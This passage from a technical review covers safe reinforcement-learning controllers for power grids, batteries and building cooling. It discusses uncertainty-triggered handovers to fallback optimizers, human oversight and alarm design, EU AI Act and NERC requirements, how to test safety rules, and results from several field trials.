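To tell them apart, several critic networks each predict the range of total rewards that could follow from a command. Each network makes several predictions, with randomly chosen parts of it switched off each time. The uncertainty score measures how far these predictions are from their average:

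$$u(s,a) = \frac{1}{B}\sum_{b=1}^{B} W_2^2(P_b, P_\star)$$

Here $P_b$ is one of the $B$ predictions and $P_\star$ is their average. The squared distance $W_2^2$ between two predictions is the average squared difference between their outcomes, paired in order from worst to best.

An invented example uses three predictions, each with a poor, a middling and a good outcome:

| Day | Prediction 1 | Prediction 2 | Prediction 3 | Average variance within predictions | Uncertainty score |
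|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Changeable but familiar | 0, 10, 20 | 0, 10, 20 | 0, 10, 20 | 66.7 | 0 |
| Unfamiliar | 4, 5, 6 | 9, 10, 11 | 14, 15, 16 | 0.7 | 16.7 |

On the changeable day, the range of possible outcomes is wide, but the networks predict similar probabilities, so the learned controller keeps running. On the unfamiliar day, each network makes a precise prediction, but the predictions differ widely.

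### Setting the threshold

A score of 16.7 can only be interpreted against a threshold. Zhang sets the threshold separately for each trained controller because scores from different controllers are not comparable. Zhang calibrates it on simulated days with demand surges, lost solar output, price spikes and similar events, and picks out the states in which the learned policy did much worse than a reference policy, either in reward or in violations of the network's limits.

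The designer then chooses what share of these bad states the threshold may miss. With 200 bad states and a tolerated miss rate of 10%, the threshold sits just above the 20 lowest scores, and the other 180 states trigger a handover. This limits missed cases but not false alarms, because the calculation leaves out the states the policy handles well.

When the score reaches the threshold, an optimization program takes over. It solves a simplified model of the network to find the cheapest commands for the current hour that keep voltages, lines and equipment within their limits.

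Zhang tested the handover on a network with 907 connection points. With a 10% miss rate, the handover removed 94.0% of the policy's excess constraint costs in the critical states and 90.7% of its shortfall in reward, but the fallback stepped in during 75.8% of the test episodes. With a 20% miss rate, the fallback stepped in during 61.5% of the episodes, and the handover still removed 88.0% of the excess constraint costs.

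Much of this benefit came from using the learned controller less. If the fallback had taken over a random 75.8% of episodes and worked perfectly in them, it would have removed about 76% of the excess on average. The score raised this to 94%, a still useful gain of roughly 18 percentage points. At the higher miss rate, the gain was roughly 26 points, from 62% to 88%. However, Zhang gives no separate handover rate for ordinary days, which an owner would need to estimate how often the learned controller would run.

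An owner might also ask why the optimizer should not run all the time, since hourly decisions would probably leave enough time for it. A learned policy can plan ahead, whereas this optimizer's calculation covers only the current hour and includes no benefit from saving battery energy for the evening. That is one possible reason to use the policy, but a conventional controller can also plan ahead, and the one Zhang ran offline as a reference broke no limits on the same network.

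### What the uncertainty score can miss

The score was hardly better than simple statistical methods at telling unfamiliar conditions from familiar ones. Given one unfamiliar and one familiar episode, it ranked the unfamiliar one higher about 97% to 99% of the time, depending on the number of critic networks. The simpler methods did so about 97% to 98% of the time.

It was much better than the simpler methods at identifying the unfamiliar episodes that caused harm. Its rank correlation was 0.61 with the loss of reward and 0.46 with excess constraint costs, where 1 would be a perfect match. The simpler methods scored between −0.22 and 0.11. This is an advantage because a controller that copes well with an unusual day can be left running.

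The uncertainty score also rose when simulated attackers falsified sensor readings. Handing control to the optimizer may not help then, because it needs correct readings too. The simulated attackers tried to lower the expected reward or raise the expected costs. An attacker who knew about the handover would also try to keep the uncertainty score low, which would be a harder test.

A command with a low score can still be unsafe. The policy learned to respect voltage and line limits through a Lagrange multiplier, and all the critics can agree on a wrong prediction. The score therefore cannot replace a check on each command.

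The rule also returns control to the learned policy as soon as the score drops below the threshold. If the score hovers around that threshold, control could switch back and forth every hour. Operators could avoid this with a second, lower threshold. For example, the fallback might take over at a score of 10 and return control only after the score has stayed below 7 for three hours.

### What a person can do in time

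A person can approve a command only if there is time to understand it, and some equipment changes too fast for that. Phaidra (2026), a company that makes AI controllers for cooling, describes servers whose power use jumps from idle to maximum within seconds. Conventional controllers respond to the coolant warming up, which delays them by three to five minutes. Phaidra's learned controller responds to the servers' power use instead, in under 10 seconds. The company says this reduced temperature overshoots by 75% to 80% in live tests. These figures come from the vendor's press release, but if the controller is anywhere near that fast, nobody can check its commands one by one.

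| System | Time available | Realistic role for a person |
|---|---|---|
| Server cooling (Phaidra) | Under 10 seconds to respond | Set limits beforehand and review the records |
| Village microgrid (Nekoei and colleagues) | 1 minute between decisions | Set limits and switch to the fallback controller |
| Data-centre cooling (Gamble and Gao) | 5 minutes between decisions | Watch trends and leave AI control if necessary |
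| Distribution network (Zhang) | 1 hour between decisions | Check unusual commands |
| Transmission grid (Fuxjäger and colleagues) | A few minutes to several hours to solve a problem | Choose among suggested actions |

The interval between decisions is only a rough guide, because a person also needs time to notice a problem, work out its cause and act. In the village microgrid, a battery covering a 500 kW shortfall would have reached its emergency floor in under eight minutes. The generator takes up to eight minutes to deliver full power after a restart. If an operator needs three minutes to notice the shortfall and two to understand it before restarting the generator, the village still loses power.

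A stop button has the same weakness. Pressing it gives the fallback controller the plant in whatever condition the learned controller left it. The button works only if the fallback can recover from that condition. The microgrid's shield checks for this before it allows a generator to stop.

### Attention, alarms and trust

Long quiet periods make supervision harder. In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge cites research showing that even a highly motivated person cannot effectively watch a display on which little happens for more than about half an hour. She also points out that operators lose skills they rarely use. An operator who takes over from an automatic controller is therefore likely to face unusual conditions with little recent practice. Regular shifts under manual or conventional control would help, though they would somewhat reduce energy savings.

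Alarms can direct an operator's attention, but operators also come to rely on them. The official American and Canadian investigation of the 2003 blackout found that alarm software at FirstEnergy, a utility in Ohio, failed early that afternoon. The control-room staff did not realize this for more than an hour, while lines failed and no alarms appeared. A supervision system for a learned controller should make it obvious when its alarms have stopped working.

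Too many alarms are also a problem. When Zhang's score is set to catch 95% of unfamiliar episodes, its false-alarm rate is about 6% at best. At that rate, an alarm that checked a controller's decisions every five minutes would go off falsely about 17 times a day. If the controller made one dangerous mistake a month, the operator would see more than 500 false alarms for each real one and might well stop reading them. Marot and colleagues' competition discouraged this kind of design by deducting each alarm from an attention budget.

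This is a good reason to make handovers automatic where the fallback is safe, and to keep alarms for cases where a person can do something useful. If operators respond to an alarm the same way every time, software can usually do it for them.

In some designs, an expert approves commands before they take effect. In the data-centre design of Zhang and colleagues, an engineer looks at a digital twin's forecast and can approve the command, change it or choose a more conservative strategy. This step is optional in the published procedure. The design was tested in the digital twin, which is also where the reported energy saving comes from, and the test did not measure how well experts caught bad commands. The engineer sees the same forecast that the software used, so an error in the twin could affect both the command and the engineer's review of it.

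Zhang and colleagues cite an industry survey in which the share of respondents who trusted AI to make decisions in data centres fell from 76% in 2022 to 58% in 2024. They attribute the fall largely to growing awareness that AI can introduce new points of failure and that its decisions are hard to understand. They treat the fall as a problem for adoption. Some of it may be healthy, because operators who trust a controller too much will approve its mistakes, although too little trust will lead them to override good commands.

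Explanations might help operators tell the difference. *LC-Opt* trains a language model to imitate a cooling controller and explain its commands in ordinary language, partly to increase users' trust. Helping operators make more accurate decisions would be a better aim, because a fluent explanation can make a bad command look reasonable. A plant could measure operators' accuracy on a training simulator by mixing deliberately bad recommendations with good ones and counting how many of the bad ones they reject. If they approve nearly everything within a few seconds, the approval step adds delay and very little safety.

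### What the law requires

The European Union's AI Act treats AI systems as high-risk if they serve as safety components in the supply of electricity. Software that prevents lines from overloading is a clearer example than a program that only decides when to buy cheap power. Article 14 requires developers to design high-risk systems so that the people overseeing them can understand the system's limits, notice abnormal behavior, override its output and stop it safely. These people must also be aware of the tendency to rely too much on automatic recommendations.

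The Act requires human oversight in proportion to the risk and to how independently the system acts, but it does not require a person to approve every command. A fast controller could therefore comply if people can monitor it and stop it safely. The EU postponed these duties in an amendment that took effect in July 2026, as the *National Law Review* reported that month. For uses such as electricity supply, they now apply from 2 December 2027.

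NERC, which writes reliability standards for the North American power grid, gives operators at most 30 minutes, and sometimes less, to bring a grid back within a limit whose violation could lead to cascading outages. This rule applies whether or not the grid uses AI. A controller that recommends actions in such an emergency has to leave enough of that time for a person to check the recommendation, carry it out and try something else if it fails.

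## Testing whether the rules made the system more reliable

A plant can have operating rules, a shield, a fallback controller and a supervisor all at once. If it runs for a year without a violation, the owner can't tell which of them helped, or whether the learned policy would have behaved well anyway. To find out, engineers have to run the system with parts switched off. They should do this in simulation, because running without the rules at a real plant could cause damage.

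### Four runs of the same test

In the basic test, engineers train one policy with the rules in force and another with only penalties or corrections, so that the second learns to act safely. They then stop all learning and run each policy with and without the rules, over the same days of weather and demand. Training results vary by chance, so they should repeat the test with several separately trained copies of each policy.

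Take some invented results for a battery with a 10% charge floor:

| Policy | Rules | Hours below the floor, per 1,000 | Lowest charge | Decisions the rules changed | Daily profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained with rules | On | 0 | 10% | 30% | $100 |
| Trained with rules | Off | 210 | 0% | None | $103 |
| Learned safety | Off | 4 | 8% | None | $97 |
| Learned safety | On | 0 | 10% | 0.5% | $96 |

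For the policy trained with rules, switching them off adds 210 hours of violations. This mostly measures how much the policy depends on the rules, because it did not need to learn the floor during training. For the policy with learned safety, the rules prevent only 4 hours of violations, which is a better estimate of what they add to a controller already trained to respect the floor.

With the rules on, the two policies differ only in their training, so the $4 difference in profit comes from training. An owner choosing between the two approaches would compare the first row with the third, but those rows differ in both training and enforcement, so we can't tell which caused the result. The community microgrid study made only the first of these four runs, so we can't attribute any of its results to the rules.

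Two more runs are worth adding. One uses the conventional controller with the same rules, to check whether learning improves on it. The other uses only the limits from equipment ratings and standards. If this second run performs just as well, the operators' own rules added nothing in the conditions tested.

### What to record

Engineers should count violations during training separately from those in operation. A policy that breaks no limits in operation may have broken hundreds while learning, which matters a great deal if it learned on real equipment. For each violation, engineers should also record how long it lasted and the furthest the system went past the limit.

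An evaluation should report interventions separately for the rules, the shield, the fallback controller and people, along with the share of time spent under fallback control. If a learned controller saves 10% when it runs, but the fallback is in control 40% of the time and saves nothing, the plant saves about 6%. The fallback also tends to take over in the hardest hours, so a violation rate based only on the remaining hours will make the learned policy look better than it is.

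Comparing earnings with the rules on and off can overstate what the rules cost. In the example, the policy trained with rules earns $3 more with them off, but some of that comes from selling energy from below the floor. A fairer benchmark is the best schedule that stays within the limits, which engineers can calculate afterwards from the actual prices and demand.

### Testing with faults

Rules matter most when something else has gone wrong, so engineers should repeat the runs with deliberate faults.

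| Fault | How to introduce it | What it tests |
|---|---|---|
| Drifting sensor | Raise the battery's charge reading by 1 percentage point a week | Whether anything detects the drift before the true charge passes the floor |
| Wrong model | Tell the shield that the battery is 95% efficient when it is 90% efficient | Whether the safety margin covers the error |
| Changed network | Disconnect a line or add a large customer | Whether the policy and the shield still predict correctly |
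| Mistaken rule | Enter a floor of 1% instead of 10% | Whether a check finds the mistake, and how many violations come first |

The test has to count violations using the true state of the plant. A meter that reads 3 points too high shows 10% when the battery is at 7%, so a test that relies on that meter will miss a violation of a 10% minimum. The true charge is available in a simulator, but a real plant needs a second, independent instrument to measure it.

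Testing with faults also shows whether two protections fail together. A drifting meter gives the same wrong reading to a charge rule and to a policy that learned to stay above the floor, so having both helps very little. When the fault is the mistaken rule, learned safety may help, because a policy that learned to stay above 10% will probably still do so. But a policy trained with the mistaken rule in place will use nearly the whole battery.

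### Why the supervisor needs a separate run

Suppose an operator watches all four runs and stops the battery every time its charge nears the floor. No run shows a violation, so the rules look useless. If the operator watches only the runs with rules, the rules will seem to have prevented violations that the operator prevented.

To measure the supervisor's contribution, engineers therefore need a separate comparison that keeps the policy, rules and faults the same and changes only whether a person can override the controller. A training simulator is the safest place for this. The faults should follow hours of uneventful operation, and the operators shouldn't know when to expect them. Engineers can then record how many faults the operators notice, how long they take to respond, and how often they override a good command. They need to test several operators, because a single one might be unusually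 alert.

Nobody would remove the supervisor from a working plant just to run an experiment. Engineers can instead log every override and simulate what would have happened without it, although the result depends on how accurate the simulation is. Testing the effect of a person's corrections during training requires comparing policies trained with and without them.

### What zero violations proves

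Suppose a controller completes 50 test days with no violation. If it has a probability $p$ of at least one violation on any day, and the days are independent, the chance of 50 clean days is $(1-p)^{50}$. The 95% upper limit on $p$ is the value that makes this chance 5%:

$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/50} \approx 0.058$$

The voltage study found zero violations in 50 episodes. If each episode counts as one independent day, a controller that breaks a limit on 5.8% of days, or about 21 days a year, would still pass this test one time in 20. The result therefore can't rule out violation rates below 5.8% with 95% confidence. Showing with the same confidence that violations occur on less than one day a year would take about 1,100 days without a violation, or three years.

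A simulator can produce 1,100 days quickly, but the result applies to the simulator, not necessarily to the real system. The days also have to be independent and typical of the year. Counting 50 days as 1,200 hours does not help, because neighbouring hours share the same weather and have similar battery charge.

A proof can cover every state in a model, including rare ones that no test would reach. *Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning for Energy-Efficient HVAC Control in Multi-Zone Residential Buildings* (2026) certifies a simulated heating and cooling policy after training. The method uses a limit on how sharply the policy's output can change with its input, and a search for a set of states that the building cannot leave once it enters. The policy passed with a margin of 2.003 °C.

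The same policy cut comfort violations by 67% compared with a rule-based controller, but did not eliminate them. Some remained either because the certificate covers different limits from the comfort limits in the simulation, or because the simulated building behaves differently from the model in the proof. The 27.6% energy saving that the study reports came from a second policy, which the team did not certify.

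A proof assumes that its model of the system is correct. A test on real equipment can reveal an error in that model, but only if the error affects the results on one of the test days.

### A field test in four reproduced houses

Ruddick, Ceusters and colleagues (2024), in *Real-world validation of safe reinforcement learning, model predictive control*, tested a controller that kept learning on real equipment while its actions passed through OptLayerPolicy. This layer combines projection with a fallback rule, and Ceusters and colleagues had earlier tested it in simulation.

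The team built four copies of a house's electrical circuit in Belgium and connected them to the public grid. Each had solar panels and a battery of 3.55 to 15.3 kWh. Nobody lived in them; electric heaters reproduced a real household's recorded consumption and the charging of an electric car with a 60 kWh battery. The main constraint was that no house should exchange more than 9.2 kW with the grid.

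Four controllers took part:

- Fixed rules stored surplus solar power, used the battery whenever the house needed it, and charged the car immediately at full power.
- A predictive controller used forecasts to plan ahead and revised its plan every 15 minutes.
- Decision trees, which are short sets of if-then conditions, chose the battery and car power. A program had selected them in simulation, testing a million candidates in each training run.
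- A reinforcement learning controller first learned to imitate the fixed rules from three months of data, then continued to learn on the equipment.

Each controller sent new commands every 15 minutes, and the projection layer checked them against the latest measurements every 5 seconds. If charging the car and the battery together would have drawn too much from the grid, the layer lowered those commands just enough to stay within the limit. (The formula printed in the paper adds the changes to the two commands before squaring them, so equal and opposite changes would cancel out. Projection normally squares them separately.)

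If the required correction was too large, the battery switched to its fixed rule and the car charged at the highest power the limit allowed. The learning controller also received a penalty whenever the layer predicted that the controller's proposed action would break a constraint.

The controllers swapped houses every day at 15:00, so that none benefited from having the best battery. Every battery had to be full at the changeover. The experiment ran from April to June 2024 and produced 48 usable days, with each controller spending 12 days in each house.

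| Controller | Measured cost | Simulated cost | Energy above the grid limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed rules | €171.7 | €166.6 | 408.4 Wh |
| Decision trees | €171.7 | €169.9 | 27.1 Wh |
| Predictive control | €172.8 | €157.8 | 295.5 Wh |
| Reinforcement learning | €216.1 | €208.6 | 593.9 Wh |

The fixed rules, decision trees and predictive control had costs within 0.6% of one another, but reinforcement learning cost 25.5% more. The paper's highlights list machine learning among the methods with equal costs, but "machine learning" there means the decision trees. The reinforcement learning controller was still exploring and had only 12 days to learn each house. In an earlier simulation, a similar controller took about two years to match predictive control. Ruddick and colleagues estimate that two years of steady improvement would cost about €334 per house in extra electricity.

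Although costs were equal, a controller with perfect knowledge of the future could have cut the bill to about €138 to €140. Programming errors raised the predictive controller's costs. One night it forecast solar power at midnight because its data had arrived in the wrong order. The decision trees had been trained on data from January to March, which gave one house a poor battery strategy for spring. In simulation, predictive control was about 5% cheaper than the fixed rules, but it lost this advantage on real equipment.

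### What the projection layer missed

All four controllers exceeded the grid limit despite the projection layer, most often because the layer's model of the batteries was wrong. The batteries delivered less power when nearly empty than the model predicted. After stopping below 10% charge, one battery would not discharge again until it had recharged above that level. The team found none of this behaviour in the manufacturers' documentation. Smaller errors came from heater calibration and from measurements that arrived at different times.

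The layer's solver also failed in 0.03% of checks, which is about five failures per house per day with a check every 5 seconds.

The table omits the most serious failure, in which the main breaker of one house blew. The commands could satisfy the constraint as written and still overload the breaker, because the layer limited only active power. The heaters also drew reactive power, and a circuit breaker responds to the current that the two produce together. Halfway through the experiment, the team added reactive power to the constraint. Measurements showed that the breaker's true limit corresponded to about 8.7 kW of active power, not 9.2 kW.

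The team discarded 19 days, two of them because of the blown breaker. Excluding those two is reasonable when comparing electricity bills, but a safety record should include them. The totals in the table also count only active power above 9.2 kW, so they miss the range between 8.7 and 9.2 kW. And a total in watt-hours doesn't show the size or length of each violation. A total of 600 Wh could mean 600 W too much for an hour or 6 kW too much for six minutes, and a breaker would respond to these very differently.

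Every controller ran with the projection layer in place, so the experiment cannot show how many violations the layer prevented. The fixed rules triggered it most often, partly because the test required a full battery at 15:00, sometimes while the car was charging. The decision trees triggered it least, probably because they charged the car more slowly.

### Later field tests

A later test shows how far a controller's performance can fall between simulation and a real plant. *The Challenges of Using Reinforcement Learning for Controlling Industrial Energy Systems* (Lademann, Vincent and colleagues, 2026) analyses a controller that ran the heating network of a research factory in Darmstadt, Germany. The network has two combined heat and power (CHP) units, a boiler and heat storage. An action mask made each CHP unit run for at least three hours once started, and a rule-based controller took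 over if the storage temperature left its permitted range.

| Measure | Simulation, rules | Simulation, learned | Real plant, rules | Real plant, learned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operating cost (cents per kWh) | 8.8 | 7.2 | 8.3 | 8.6 |
| Shortfall below target temperature (°C) | 1.1 | 0.9 | 1.1 | 3.5 |
| Energy efficiency | 69.7% | 72.1% | 74.7% | 72.4% |

In simulation, the learned controller was 18% cheaper than the rules and kept the water slightly closer to its target. On the real plant, it was slightly more expensive, and the water fell short of its target by three times as much as under the rules. Lademann and colleagues attribute the difference between the simulated and real results to the simulation, even though engineers had calibrated it with plant data. But the simulation covered 90 days and the real test only three, and the two controllers started with different storage temperatures.

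The hard limits did little to prevent the shortfall. The mask governed only how long the heat and power units ran. In production mode, the target was 70 °C at the top of the storage tank, but the fallback took over only when the middle of the tank fell below 45 °C, so the water could be much too cool without triggering it. The published averages also include any time under the fallback, so they do not measure the learned policy alone.

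In *Comparative Field Deployment of Model-Based Reinforcement Learning and Model Predictive Control*, Mulayim, Pergantis and colleagues (2025) tested the two types of controller for about a month each in an occupied house in Indiana. After adjusting for the weather, they estimated that the heat pump used 18.1% less energy with predictive control and 20.9% less with reinforcement learning than with a constant thermostat setting. The 95% confidence intervals overlap widely (4.4% to 30.9% and 2.6% to 38.3%), so the test doesn't show which controller saves more energy.

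The reinforcement learning controller kept the house cooler, and the occupants complained of discomfort three times. Some of its saving may therefore have come from providing less heat. The controllers also ran two years apart, with predictive control in early 2023 and reinforcement learning in early 2025. Luo and colleagues avoided this problem in their cooling trials by alternating controllers every day.

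Both controllers in the house had hard limits on heating power, but the limits applied only to planned power. The controllers could send the thermostat only a temperature, and the heat pump sometimes used very different amounts of power than planned. A limit on a controller's plan is a hard constraint on the equipment only if the equipment follows the plan.

Mulayim and colleagues also cite an earlier comparison in a commercial building, where controllers often failed because of communication errors. The tests should therefore include a lost connection.

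### Why percentages from different studies cannot be ranked

The same violation can produce very different percentages, depending on whether a study counts readings, hours or days. Suppose a feeder has 38 voltage readings an hour, and a single reading in a day is outside its limits. That is 0.1% of the readings, 4% of the hours and 100% of the days. A study that reports violations in 0.1% of readings may therefore describe a less reliable system than one that reports them in 4% of hours.

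Percentage reductions also depend on the baseline. Cutting violations by 67% from 300 hours a year leaves 99 hours, while cutting them by 50% from 10 hours leaves 5, so the controller with the smaller percentage reduction has far fewer violations. The 67% reduction in the certified heating study is measured against a rule-based controller, and if that controller was badly tuned, any policy would look good by comparison.

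Comfort limits in buildings vary just as much. Haghighat Damavandi and colleagues describe one study that reports an effect on comfort of less than 0.5 °C, another that keeps temperatures within 1.2 °C of the setpoint, and a third that keeps the predicted share of dissatisfied occupants below 10%. Converting between these measures would require the original temperature records and, for the third, assumptions about the occupants. The review recommends reporting a controller's violations in the same terms as its guarantee.

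Energy savings are also hard to compare. *Artificial Intelligence for Energy Optimization in Data Centers* cites an earlier review in which savings ranged from about 5% to 90% for simple search methods and from 2% to 89% for machine learning. These ranges probably reflect different baselines and system boundaries, since the same saving is a much smaller share of a whole building's energy than of its cooling energy. The paper proposes that every study state its baseline, the equipment it counts, where the test took place, and the violations during learning and operation. In the work it reviewed, only studies of safe reinforcement learning reported violations.

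These problems matter more because few controllers have run side by side on real plant. Of the 28 data-centre control studies in that review, 18 (64%, with a 95% interval of 46% to 82%) used only simulation or recorded data, two used a test facility or field site, and three used a working data centre. The other five were analytical or measurement studies. One person classified the studies from their abstracts, so the exact counts are uncertain.

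Haghighat Damavandi and colleagues cite a survey in which 11% of reinforcement learning studies had reached a real building. In another survey they cite, only seven studies, or 14%, reported more than 12 months of continuous operation in a real building, and none reported more than 24. In homes, the four field tests before the one in Indiana lasted 43 days in total. Even the longest of these trials would miss most faults that take several years to develop, such as the slow wear of a chiller or a gradual drift in its sensors.
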